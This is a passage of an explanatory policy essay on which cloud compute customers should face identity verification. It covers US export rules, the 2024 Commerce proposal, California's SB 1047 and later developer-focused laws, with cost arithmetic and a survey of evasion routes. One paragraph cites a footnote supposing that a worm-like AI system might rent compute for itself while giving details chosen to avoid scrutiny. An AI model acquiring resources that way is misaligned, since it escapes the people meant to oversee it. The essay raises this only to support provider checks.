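# Which cloud customers should have to prove who they are

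## What customer verification is, and three answers to whom it should cover

Customer verification means collecting a customer's identity details and checking them against documents or other evidence. Banks have done it for decades under the name "know your customer", or KYC. In recent years governments and researchers have proposed that compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power ("compute"), should do it too. Attackers can rent servers as easily as a web shop can, and a foreign military that cannot buy advanced AI chips may still be able to rent them. Some proposals would verify only foreign customers, others every customer above a certain amount of compute, and others everyone.

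### How renting compute works

Few AI developers own the machines they use. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) attributes this to the cost of building and running data centres, which is impractical for most developers. Developers usually rent machines through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies servers, storage and networks, and the customer chooses what software to run on them.

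A small customer opens an account on a web page, enters an email address and a card number, picks a type of machine, logs in from anywhere and pays by the hour. A large customer negotiates a contract, which often fixes the total amount of compute in advance, and gets a cluster, which is many machines joined into one system by fast network links. Either way, the hardware stays in the provider's building. The provider can therefore cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a company that sells a chip cannot take it back. Egan and Heim base much of their case on that difference.

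Hourly billing also gives the provider a meter. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* contains the formula, which needs nothing beyond allocation logs, invoices and usage figures (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes it for audits of restricted customers):

compute used (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

FLOP are floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs, and utilisation is the share of its peak speed that the chip reaches. For example, 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations if they run at 40% utilisation for 90 days. One such chip running at the same rate for ten hours performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, roughly one four-millionth as many. The provider can work out both totals without looking at what the customer ran.

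### What a provider knows before any law applies

Providers know much less about who is paying. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked the industry what it collected before opening an account. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that writes US export rules, reported the answers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers had no uniform set of data, though they normally required an email address and a payment method.

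Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compiled a longer list of what providers know about their customers, using the privacy policies of large and small providers and conversations with them. Providers hold names, billing addresses, card and bank details, phone numbers, the IP addresses customers connect from, and sometimes government identity documents. Customers can fake much of this, but they can hardly fake how many chips they rented or for how long, because the provider generates those records itself. Providers typically cannot inspect customers' code and data, by design. The typical provider therefore has good records of customers' usage but patchy records of their identity.

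A company can secure an account without knowing who is behind it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to oversee AI models in use, separates "authenticated account identity" from full regulatory KYC. One of its examples of the former is Amazon's Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models. Amazon identifies each customer within its own access system and keeps an audit log, so it can establish that the same account made two requests, but this doesn't establish whether the name on the account is true. Some companies go further in particular cases. Anthropic's privacy policy, for example, provides for collecting identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances.

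When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US cloud providers had no legal obligation to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips.

### Four jobs that go by one name

"KYC" and "verification" both get used loosely for four separate jobs, and a law can impose one of them without the rest.

The provider first asks the customer for details and records them. In January 2024 BIS proposed that US providers collect at least the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account. The bureau left out national identity numbers because it considered collecting them unduly burdensome.

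Verifying means checking those details against something the customer does not control. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have let each provider choose its own method, with or without documents, as long as the provider could form "a reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. Each provider would also have had to decide in advance what to do if the check failed, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely while trying again.

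When the customer is a company, verification includes finding its beneficial owners, the people who own or control it directly or through other companies. Egan and Heim propose that providers record each owner's full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number, and check what they can against official registries.

Judging risk means deciding how much concern a customer warrants once the provider knows who they are. The same paper lists warning signs: a match with the US Entity List (foreign organisations that US suppliers may not freely sell to), directors with current ties to research institutions in a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than leading models need. Banks repeat this judgement for as long as the account stays open. For the riskiest customers they may commission intelligence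 reports on the owners, and Heim and colleagues think compute providers might have to do the same when a well-funded customer is actively hiding.

Each job catches different customers. Verification is meant to stop someone who gets through collection with a stolen card and a plausible name. A shell company with genuine incorporation papers passes verification, and only a search for its owners will identify the person behind it. A foreign military institute that applies openly under its own name passes all three checks, so whether to accept it depends on the judgement of risk. The jobs can also apply to different groups of customers. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have collected details from every prospective customer but verified only the foreign ones.

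According to Egan and Heim, banks took on these duties slowly. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply, and so did evasion, as customers split transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to promote common international standards, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 amended the Bank Secrecy Act. US banks must now run an identification programme, find beneficial owners, assess risk, keep monitoring and report suspicious activity. One estimate put the US cost of financial-crime compliance at $40.7 billion in 2022, but that covers far more than identity checks, so it is a poor guide to what a cloud company would pay.

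### The US instruments

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign persons who obtain accounts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, extended the plan to foreign resellers (Arnold & Porter 2024), which rent compute from a provider and rent it out to others. It also called for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

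The BIS proposal of January 2024 would have carried out both orders by requiring each provider to write a procedure called a Customer Identification Program (CIP) and update it every year. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

The newest instrument is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, while the bureau still collects comments. It is a chip licensing rule, not an identification law. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its advanced AI chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies from certain countries, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim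 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power, which regulators can add up across chips.

The duty applies to the chips, but nobody can comply without checking customers. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts, so an exporter or data centre gains nothing by not asking. BIS therefore requires both to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. A chip rule in the Federal Register in January 2026 set a partial precedent by making KYC procedures against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain licences for exports to China. The November rule is still a real change, because the bureau had held since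 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### Three scopes and six customers

Six invented customers make the differences between the scopes easier to see.

- (a) A US company rents 20,000 AI chips.
- (b) A Delaware company rents compute, and a Singapore firm holds 40% of it, while a resident of Shenzhen holds 60% of the Singapore firm.
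- (c) A student in Nairobi rents one chip by the hour.
- (d) A Chinese state university buys compute through a reseller.
- (e) A foreign doctoral student works on a US university's account.
- (f) A startup has had its account for five years, and a foreign group has just bought the company.

Under a foreign-only duty, the provider must verify every customer from outside its own country, whatever the size of the rental, and need not verify anyone else. The 2024 proposal defines a foreign customer as one that is not a "United States person". The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the proposal by describing hackers who rent American servers, use them to steal data or probe critical infrastructure, and then quickly move to new ones. A foreign-only duty covers the student in Nairobi but not the US company with 20,000 chips. It also covers the Chinese university if the duty extends to the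 reseller. Whether it covers the Delaware company and the startup depends on how the rule treats owners. The doctoral student is not the customer, because the university holds the account.

Under a compute threshold, the provider must verify every customer, domestic or foreign, whose rental exceeds a stated amount, and need not verify anyone below it. Egan and Heim proposed initially setting the threshold at the number of operations used to train models such as GPT-4, a level only a handful of models had reached in 2023. They chose it partly because a firm that can spend the estimated $50 million it took to train GPT-4 can also afford the paperwork. They accept that the threshold would miss smaller models, some of which already raise concerns about biochemical weapons. The student in Nairobi falls below it by a factor of millions. The US company is covered once it has run its chips for long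 enough if the threshold counts total operations, but can be covered from the first minute if it counts capacity, as TPP does.

If the duty covers everyone, the provider must verify every customer, domestic or foreign, even one renting a single chip by the hour. According to the bureau's summary, commenters in the 2021 consultation generally supported verifying all prospective customers. But this is weak evidence of consensus, because the department received 21 comments, and some of them predicted that capable attackers would get around any identity check. Even this broad duty covers only the account holder. The university in (e) would have to identify itself, but its doctoral student would not unless a further rule required it.

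The first two scopes can be combined with "or" or with "and", and the choice makes a large difference to who is covered. Heim and colleagues want "or". They would keep the duty for foreign customers and add domestic ones who use compute at the scale of the most advanced AI systems, which would cover the US company, the student in Nairobi and the Chinese university. The training reports under Executive Order 14110 used "and", since they concerned customers who were foreign and were also training a large model. The November 2026 rule also uses "and", with a narrower set of countries. An "and" rule leaves out the US company and the student, and among the clear cases it covers only the Chinese university, if the university rents enough compute.

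## Foreign customers only, and how a provider can tell who is foreign

Of the three scopes, the US government has written out only the foreign-only duty in detail. Its January 2024 proposal would have required providers to verify the identities of foreign customers but not domestic ones. Providers would first have had to work out which customers were foreign, which is most of the difficulty.

### Reasons for covering only foreigners

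The strongest reason to check only foreign customers is legal. The proposal rests on President Trump's order of January 2021, which relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That act lets a president regulate certain transactions after declaring an emergency. The emergency in this case, declared in April 2015, concerns cyberattacks that originate or are directed from outside the United States, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The act covers transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has some interest. That normally excludes an American renting a server from an American company, so a rule that required the same check of everyone would probably need another law behind it.

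The threat described in the order is also foreign. Attackers abroad rent American servers partly so that their traffic looks domestic, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*. The Bureau of Industry and Security says investigators often cannot get a customer's details through legal process before the attacker has moved on and destroyed the evidence. The 2021 order also lets the Commerce Department bar or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or for people in a particular country. A provider cannot enforce a country ban without knowing which of its customers are there.

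Finally, requiring providers to verify only foreign customers spares citizens the paperwork, at least in principle. The bureau wrote that providers would not have to verify accounts that US persons open for themselves, unless a foreign owner joins the account or the customer resells part of it to a foreigner.

It is much less clear how much harm such a rule would prevent. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, accepted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that foreign attackers abuse US cloud services, but complained that the government had published little about how. Its main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. ITIF doubted that customer verification would have stopped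 it. The bureau conceded that it could not calculate the number of attacks or the dollar value of the benefits. The case for the rule therefore rests on a believable account of how attackers behave, with no estimate of how many an identity check would turn away.

### What the 2024 proposal would have required

The bureau defined a foreign person as anyone who is not a US person. A US person is a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder), a company or other body organised under US law, or anyone located in the United States. An Indian engineer in Seattle on a work visa is therefore a US person, and so is an American who has lived in Shenzhen for twenty years. A Canadian dentist in Toronto and a Russian intelligence officer in Moscow are both foreign, and providers would have had to verify both. A Delaware company is a US person whoever owns it, but providers would still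 have had to verify any foreigner who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it.

The provider's nationality matters too. The bureau did not count a foreign subsidiary of a US cloud company as a US provider. A customer in Berlin who signed with a German subsidiary might therefore not have had to prove who they were, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller of its parent's services.

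Each provider's Customer Identification Program (CIP) would have started with a procedure for deciding whether a prospective customer and all of its beneficial owners were US persons. For foreign customers, the bureau wanted more than the contact and payment details that providers commonly hold. A foreign company would have had to name its beneficial owners and the country under whose laws it was organised. All foreign customers would have had to state where they would use the service from, and the provider would have logged the IP address, date and time of each access. BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, called the location requirement impractical because one customer may use a service from dozens of places at once.

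Providers would normally have checked a customer's identity before opening an account. Their rules for failed checks would have had to cover what the customer could do with the account while the provider kept trying to verify them and when to close the account, and to give some redress to honest customers who could not prove who they were. Providers would have kept the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

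Every year the provider would also have told the Commerce Department how many foreign customers it had failed to verify, and when it would close their accounts if they remained unverified. That count would not have included foreigners who had passed as American.

A provider could have avoided these requirements by running an approved Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, a written system, approved by senior management, for spotting and responding to warning signs of malicious use. The Commerce Secretary would have decided each application after consulting the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Voluntarily helping investigators or belonging to a consortium that analyses threat data would have counted in an applicant's favour. The Secretary could have withdrawn the exemption at any time. Exempt providers would still have had to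 report foreigners training large AI models.

An exempt provider would not have needed to sort its customers by nationality for the CIP, so the exemption could have done more than the definition of "foreign" to determine the rule's scope in practice. BSA supported the exemption and wanted providers with recognised security certifications to qualify without a formal application. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, was doubtful because the bureau's list of warning signs includes suspicious identity evidence, which a provider will see only if it already collects identity evidence. The bureau had also set no deadline for deciding applications.

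The bureau's estimate of the cost ran from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The top figure is more than 600 times the bottom one, mainly because the bureau did not know how many companies it was regulating. It counted 25 providers at the low end, and 1,837 firms if every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud services. The part of the high estimate that covers actually checking customers, $71.5 million, comes from a short multiplication:

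1,837 firms × 1,000 new accounts a year × about $39 per check ≈ $71.5 million

The $39 pays for 20 minutes of a manager's time. The coalition disputed all three numbers. It thought the relevant industry category included over 17,000 firms, and it cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. One of its members estimated that just setting up a programme would take a smaller company a year of engineering work and over $1 million. The comparison with banks is probably unfair, since a bank taking on a corporate client has far more to check than a host renting out a small server. The objection to the number of accounts is much stronger. The bureau itself observed that four large providers dominate the market, and the figure of 1,000 new accounts a year cannot be right for any of them.

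### Where the proposal stands

No final version of the proposed rule had appeared by early December 2026, and there is no sign of a formal withdrawal. The revocation of President Biden's order removed the authority for the duties on foreign resellers and for the reports on AI training. But the 2021 order, which supplied the authority for verifying foreign customers, still appears in the March 2026 notice that continued the cyber emergency. The proposal's core requirement, to verify foreign customers, therefore seems to have kept its legal basis.

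The interim final rule of November 2026 is separate from the 2024 proposal and does not revive the CIP. The government's number for the rule is 0694-AK50, according to the link in the BIS (2026) press release, and its number for the proposal is 0694-AJ35.

### Sorting everyone in order to check some

If a provider's sign-up page asks customers whether they are US persons and accepts their answers, any foreigner can avoid the check by answering yes. ITIF made this point and called such evasion trivial. To catch false answers, the provider has to examine the people who answered yes, and nearly all of them are Americans.

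Organisations with different interests raised the same objection. BSA wrote that providers would in practice have to verify all their customers to learn which were foreign, and search for the owners of every company regardless of its size or risk. The coalition argued that anyone on the internet might be foreign, so a provider can be confident that a customer is not foreign only by verifying everyone. The most alarmed letter, *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), came from the Consumer Choice Center, a consumer advocacy organisation. It predicted that every American would end up handing over the same information, and that thousands of providers would then hold data worth stealing. BSA and the coalition speak for companies that would have borne the cost, so their predictions deserve some suspicion, but that does not affect the logic of the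 objection.

The bureau's draft regulation supports the critics more than its commentary does. The bureau wrote in its commentary that providers would not have to verify US persons. But the draft regulation requires a provider to use "reasonable due diligence to ascertain the true identity" of anyone who claims to be a US person. The rule stops applying to an account once the provider has verified, by the same kinds of methods it uses for foreigners, that the customer and all the beneficial owners are US persons. Americans would therefore have had to pass an identity check to be exempt.

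Agencies normally reply to comments when they publish a final rule, so these letters have no formal answer. The closest thing to one is two questions in the proposal. The bureau asked whether the data it wanted providers to collect would let them identify foreign customers and, if not, what else they might need. It also asked whether to require providers to securely delete data on accounts that turned out to belong only to US persons. The second question makes sense only if the bureau expected providers to collect data on US persons.

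How much identification an American would have had to provide is less clear. The coalition assumed that providers must be "certain", but the draft requires reasonable diligence and a reasonable belief, and allows checks without documents. A match against a commercial database might have been enough for most people. But the bureau never said which methods would suffice, and the coalition put the possible civil penalty at up to $250,000 per violation, so a cautious provider might well have asked everyone for a passport.

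The difficulty of telling who is foreign also weakens the legal argument for a foreign-only rule. According to the coalition, IEEPA gives the Commerce Department no power over dealings entirely between US persons, yet the rule would have made providers collect and keep information about those dealings. A defender of the rule could reply that providers cannot find the foreign transactions without asking every customer, so asking Americans is only a means to a lawful end. No court has had to decide between these positions, because the rule never took effect.

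### Four answers for one customer

Even an honest customer may not know whether to tick the box. A consultant might, for example, be a Brazilian citizen who lives in Lisbon, runs her business through an Estonian company, and opens a cloud account from a hotel room in Chicago. Her nationality, residence, location and company's place of incorporation involve four different countries.

If she opens the account in her own name, the 2024 definition makes her a US person because she is in Chicago. She becomes foreign when she flies home, and the definition does not specify when her status is determined. If she opens it in the company's name, the customer is an Estonian company and presumably foreign. If she used a Delaware company instead, the customer would be a US person. The provider would then look at the company's owner, who would also be a US person until she flew home.

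Each document proves only one of these points. Her passport proves that she is Brazilian, but not that she is foreign under the bureau's definition, because a Brazilian may hold a green card or be in the United States. A Portuguese electricity bill proves where she lives, which is not one of the four tests. One good piece of evidence can establish that a customer is a US person, but showing that someone is foreign means ruling out citizenship, permanent residence and presence in the country. Providers would probably have treated every doubtful customer as foreign, which would have been safe for them but inconvenient for many Americans.

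The November 2026 chip rule uses yet another test for who is foreign. According to Morrison Foerster, the test is whether a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The Delaware subsidiary of a Shanghai company is a US person under the 2024 definition but a Chinese customer under the 2026 one. The 2026 rule does not cover the consultant. A law limited to "foreign customers" could cover very different people depending on which test its drafters choose.

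### Telling without verifying everyone

A provider that doesn't want to check every customer's passport can look for other signs of whether a customer is foreign. Five are easy to get, but each can make an American look foreign or a foreigner look American.

| Evidence | What it shows | An American it may misclassify | How a foreigner passes as American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | What the customer claims | A visa holder in Texas who thinks of himself as foreign | Ticks the box |
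| Country of the payment card | Where the issuing bank is | A US citizen in Berlin with a German card | Uses a stolen US card |
| Billing address | Where the bill supposedly goes | The same citizen, with a Berlin address | Gives the stolen card's address, or rents a US mailbox |
| Network (IP) address | Roughly where the last machine in the connection is | A New Yorker on holiday in Rome | Connects through a VPN or a rented US server |
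| Phone number | The number's country code, and that the customer can receive a message on it | A recent immigrant who has kept an old number | Rents a US number online |

The network address is the most awkward of the five. Anyone physically in the United States counts as a US person, so a provider that could trust the address would often need nothing else. But the attackers described in the proposal rent American servers to appear to be in the United States. That tactic led the government to write the rule, and it also prevents providers from applying the rule in the simplest way, by checking the address.

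Combining the signs helps less because they can be wrong together. Someone who buys a stolen US card usually needs the owner's name and address to use it, so two or three of the signs are wrong but still match one another. ITIF expected the people the government most wants to find to use stolen payment details, shell companies and verified accounts bought on underground markets. A bought account also gets past full verification, since the provider has already checked a real person and approved the account.

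The coalition nevertheless proposed that the government accept these signs. Under its suggested safe harbours (conditions under which a provider counts as compliant), a provider could treat a customer as a US person if they had a US network address at sign-up, had a US billing address or certified that they were one. Cheap services aimed at individuals and small businesses would be exempt from the CIP requirements. The proposal would almost completely solve the privacy problem for Americans. But it would let in anyone with a VPN, so it would stop hardly any careful attacker, and it would exempt the small, quickly abandoned server accounts that gave rise to the rule. The trade-off is that a stricter test would affect every American customer.

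There is little data on how often any of these methods fails. The coalition quotes NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a report by a committee that advises the president on telecommunications. The committee had heard of no rigorous studies comparing ways to tell domestic abusers from foreign ones. It concluded that verifying foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse, and that identity fraud would grow to meet attackers' demand for respectable-looking accounts. ITIF quotes the same report to make the broader point that no technical method separates foreign from domestic abuse quickly and accurately at scale. These are expert judgements, and the lack of studies limits the committee's own conclusion too. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took the opposite view, calling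 the identification requirement an important step "despite its limitations".

### How many honest customers for each false one

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 300,000 belong to foreigners. Of those foreigners, 99% say they are foreign, and the provider verifies all 297,000 of them. The other 3,000 falsely declare themselves domestic.

Those 3,000 now sit among 700,000 genuine domestic customers. To find them all by verification, the provider has to check 703,000 accounts, which means about 233 honest customers for each false declaration:

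700,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 233

At the bureau's price of $39 a check, the extra checks would cost about $27.4 million, or roughly $9,100 for each false declaration found, even if the check never fails. Checking the customers who declared themselves foreign would cost another $11.6 million. In total, one provider of this size would spend $39 million, more than half of what the bureau allowed for a year of customer checks across the whole industry.

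The result depends heavily on how many foreign customers lie. If 10% do, 30,000 of them are among the 730,000 accounts declared domestic, and the provider checks about 23 honest customers for each liar. A stricter rule might raise that share, because the more unpleasant the check on foreign customers becomes, the more reason they have to claim to be domestic.

Most people who made false declarations would not be attackers either. A student in Lagos might lie to avoid uploading an identity card. If 1 in 100 of the original 3,000 were a threat, the provider would check 703,000 accounts to find 30 people, or more than 23,000 accounts for each person found.

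A provider could do better by verifying only the declared domestic accounts whose card, address, network and phone don't match. Suppose this check catches 80% of the false declarations and wrongly flags 2% of the honest domestic customers. The provider then verifies 16,400 accounts instead of 703,000, with about six honest customers for each false one, and 686,000 Americans never see the form. It misses 600 of the 3,000 false declarations. Any attackers among the 3,000 would mostly be among those 600, because a state hacking group would readily buy a stolen card and a US phone number to avoid the form, while the student in Lagos is unlikely to.

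## Domestic customers that a foreign-only duty leaves out

Even if a provider could perfectly separate foreign customers from American ones, a foreign-only duty would not require it to learn anything about an American who rents servers to commit fraud, or about an American company training one of the world's largest AI models. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered the company but not the fraudster.

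### The argument for covering them

One argument for covering domestic customers is that the danger of compute depends on how customers use it, whatever their nationality, and Americans can use it dangerously too. Another is that a rule that checks only foreigners gives them a reason to pose as Americans.

Whether nationality matters depends on the danger. Egan and Heim worry that future AI models could run sophisticated cyberattacks, help non-experts design biological weapons, or cause harm in ways nobody expected. A model trained by an Ohio company carries those risks as much as one trained by a foreign company, so they want customer identification to lay the groundwork for domestic safety rules as well as to close a gap in export controls. Nationality is central to export controls, because an American company may lawfully do a training run that the US government wants to deny to a Chinese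 military institute. Ordinary cybercrime falls in between. An attack from a rented server does the same damage whoever rents it, but American police can subpoena, search and arrest an American suspect, so having a name on file helps them less than it would with a suspect abroad.

Americans are as able as anyone to train a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California alone. Americans' share of the crime committed on American servers is much less clear, since the presidential advisory committee NSTAC reported a lack of studies. The 2024 federal proposal describes foreign attackers because the emergency it relies on concerns them, so its focus is not evidence that domestic attackers are rare.

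Under a foreign-only duty, a foreigner could easily avoid the check by claiming to be American. If everyone were checked, an attacker would need an identity that passes the check, but NSTAC expected fraudsters to supply one. The risk of foreigners posing as Americans therefore supports checking Americans only to the extent that the check is hard to beat. Nobody has observed this evasion directly, because no foreign-only identification rule for cloud customers has taken effect in the United States. At present, foreign customers may not even need to hide. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), a letter in Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, recounts how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This came to light only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese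 procurement documents.

Even if all three claims hold, they show only that domestic customers can be dangerous. Identifying them is worthwhile if somebody would use the information to prevent harm or find the culprit, and that varies a good deal by type of customer.

### Whom the duty misses

The most important domestic customers are the developers of the largest models. A company that rents tens of thousands of chips negotiates a contract, so its provider already knows who it is, but the provider has no duty to tell the government. Egan and Heim think officials could use such information to find out which companies are working at the frontier and to check whether they keep their voluntary safety commitments.

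Some of these developers own their data centres and rent nothing. A duty that applied only to rentals would burden a startup but spare a large company doing the same work in its own data centres. Egan and Heim suggest that large companies might keep equivalent records of their internal use, and Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to avoid the duty by classing its usage as internal.

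A domestic criminal running a phishing operation may need only a few cheap servers, and the provider may know nothing about the renter except a card number. An identity check could deter some of these criminals and help police trace others. But they would use too little compute to reach any threshold, so covering them means checking every small account.

Domestic fronts are American companies that rent compute for a foreign buyer. A foreign-only duty could catch some of them, since the 2024 proposal would have made providers look for foreign owners behind American companies. But such a duty misses a front whose owner on paper is an American acting for someone else.

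Egan and Heim also raise the possibility, in a footnote, that an AI system spreading like a computer worm might try to acquire compute for itself. They want providers to make sure that whoever opens an account is a legitimate legal entity. Such a system would presumably give whatever details attracted the least scrutiny, and under a foreign-only duty those would be American ones.

### California's SB 1047

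The clearest attempt to cover domestic customers was California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models. Most of it concerned developers, but section 22604 would have imposed duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster". The state Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

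The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a computing cluster as machines that can train AI, are joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and have a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that peak takes 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, which each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The operator's duties apply when a customer uses enough compute to train a "covered model". Until 2027, that means a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, costing more than $100 million at market prices. A lower limit applies to further training of a model that is already covered. These duties cover American and foreign customers alike.

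For each such customer the operator had to obtain:

- the customer's identity
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the business purpose of the rental

The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, log the IP address and time of each access, and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly. It had to keep its records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. If a customer repeatedly used that much compute, the operator had to validate the customer's details and repeat the assessment before each use. An earlier draft had required validation once a year (mark-up published by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

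The section mostly required operators to collect information, with little verification. It did not mention beneficial owners or specify when operators should turn a customer away. The penalty for a first violation could not exceed $50,000, or 0.05% of the $100 million that training a new model had to cost before the duty applied.

The cost condition made the duty's reach depend on the price of chips. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours on the chips in the example:

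10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour the run costs about $139 million, so the operator must identify the customer, but at $1 an hour it costs $69 million and the operator need not. The Assembly committee noted that falling prices could take dangerous models out of the bill's scope, and that the legislature might then have to change the cost figure.

The bill also did not make clear when the duty began. The section applied "when a customer utilizes" enough compute, yet it required the operator to question the "prospective customer", and it set no period over which to count the compute. A company with 20,000 of these chips would need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. If those chips were the provider's whole cluster, the provider would have had no duty, because the cluster would have been too small to meet the bill's definition of a computing cluster.

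When the bill passed, its author believed that no existing model was large enough to be covered. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted the author's view that the largest models had used only about 10²⁵ operations. The bill deliberately targeted the next generation of models, because the author argued that performance rises predictably with compute and that existing models already showed warning signs. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that size is a poor proxy for risk, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one.

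Newsom made much the same objection in his veto message. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He mentioned compute providers once, when describing the bill, and did not object to identifying their customers. His criticism of the threshold still applies to section 22604, which borrowed it, but his reasoning could support identifying more customers as easily as fewer.

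In July the AI developer Anthropic (2024) had asked legislators to delete the section, arguing that it duplicated "existing federal requirements" and fell outside the scope of developer safety. No such federal requirement existed. According to the law firm DWT, the Commerce Department had only proposed its identification rule, which concerned foreign customers. In a second letter in August, Anthropic (2024) listed the section among the points that amendments had not addressed, but predicted that the burdens would probably be manageable if the state applied the law judiciously. Anthropic also rents compute on a large scale, so the rule would probably have applied to it. The veto is weak evidence against identifying domestic customers, since the section seems to have played little part in it.

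### Regulating the developers instead

The final text of SB 53, California's next law on large AI models, kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped section 22604's duty on private clusters (California Legislature, *CA SB53*, 2025). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relies on disclosure instead of SB 1047's technical mandates. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also place their duties on large developers.

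These laws may make identification through the cloud unnecessary for the customers that matter most. Few developers work at this scale, they are well known in the industry, and they have to disclose far more about their models than a provider could learn from an invoice. A developer law can also reach work that a provider would miss by measuring compute use. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts the original training together with any later modification. A company could apparently exceed that threshold by adding a little training to someone else's very large model, using a few rented chips.

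The weakness of a developer law is that it depends on developers coming forward. Heim and colleagues point out that regulators rely heavily on what AI companies report about themselves, and that companies have growing incentives to obscure that information. The researchers want compute providers to be a first line of detection, to complement the rules for developers, not replace them. A provider's records could show that a company had trained a very large model without disclosing it.

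Identifying domestic customers could also reveal developers that use a lot of compute but don't have large revenues. Under the FRONTIER Act, only a "large frontier developer" must publish a safety framework. To qualify, the developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and stay outside that duty. Such a laboratory would be hard to keep secret, though, because it would have to rent at least tens of millions of dollars' worth of compute. Requiring providers to report their few largest customers would probably find it without a general identification programme.

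Developer laws do nothing about the other customers that a foreign-only duty misses. A phishing gang doesn't train frontier models, and a front company renting 2,000 chips for a foreign laboratory might never come near 10²⁶ operations, even though it is a serious concern for export control.

Congress does not seem close to filling the gap either. The FRONTIER Act as introduced defines 22 terms, none of which is a compute provider or a cloud service, and its frameworks and audits are duties of developers. The other two prominent bills of 2026 also deal mainly with developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law. Members of Congress who have proposed customer checks by cloud companies have tended to focus on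 foreign customers. A bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in January would create know-your-customer rules to determine whether "specified foreign entities" are training AI models in American data centres.

### What the law allows

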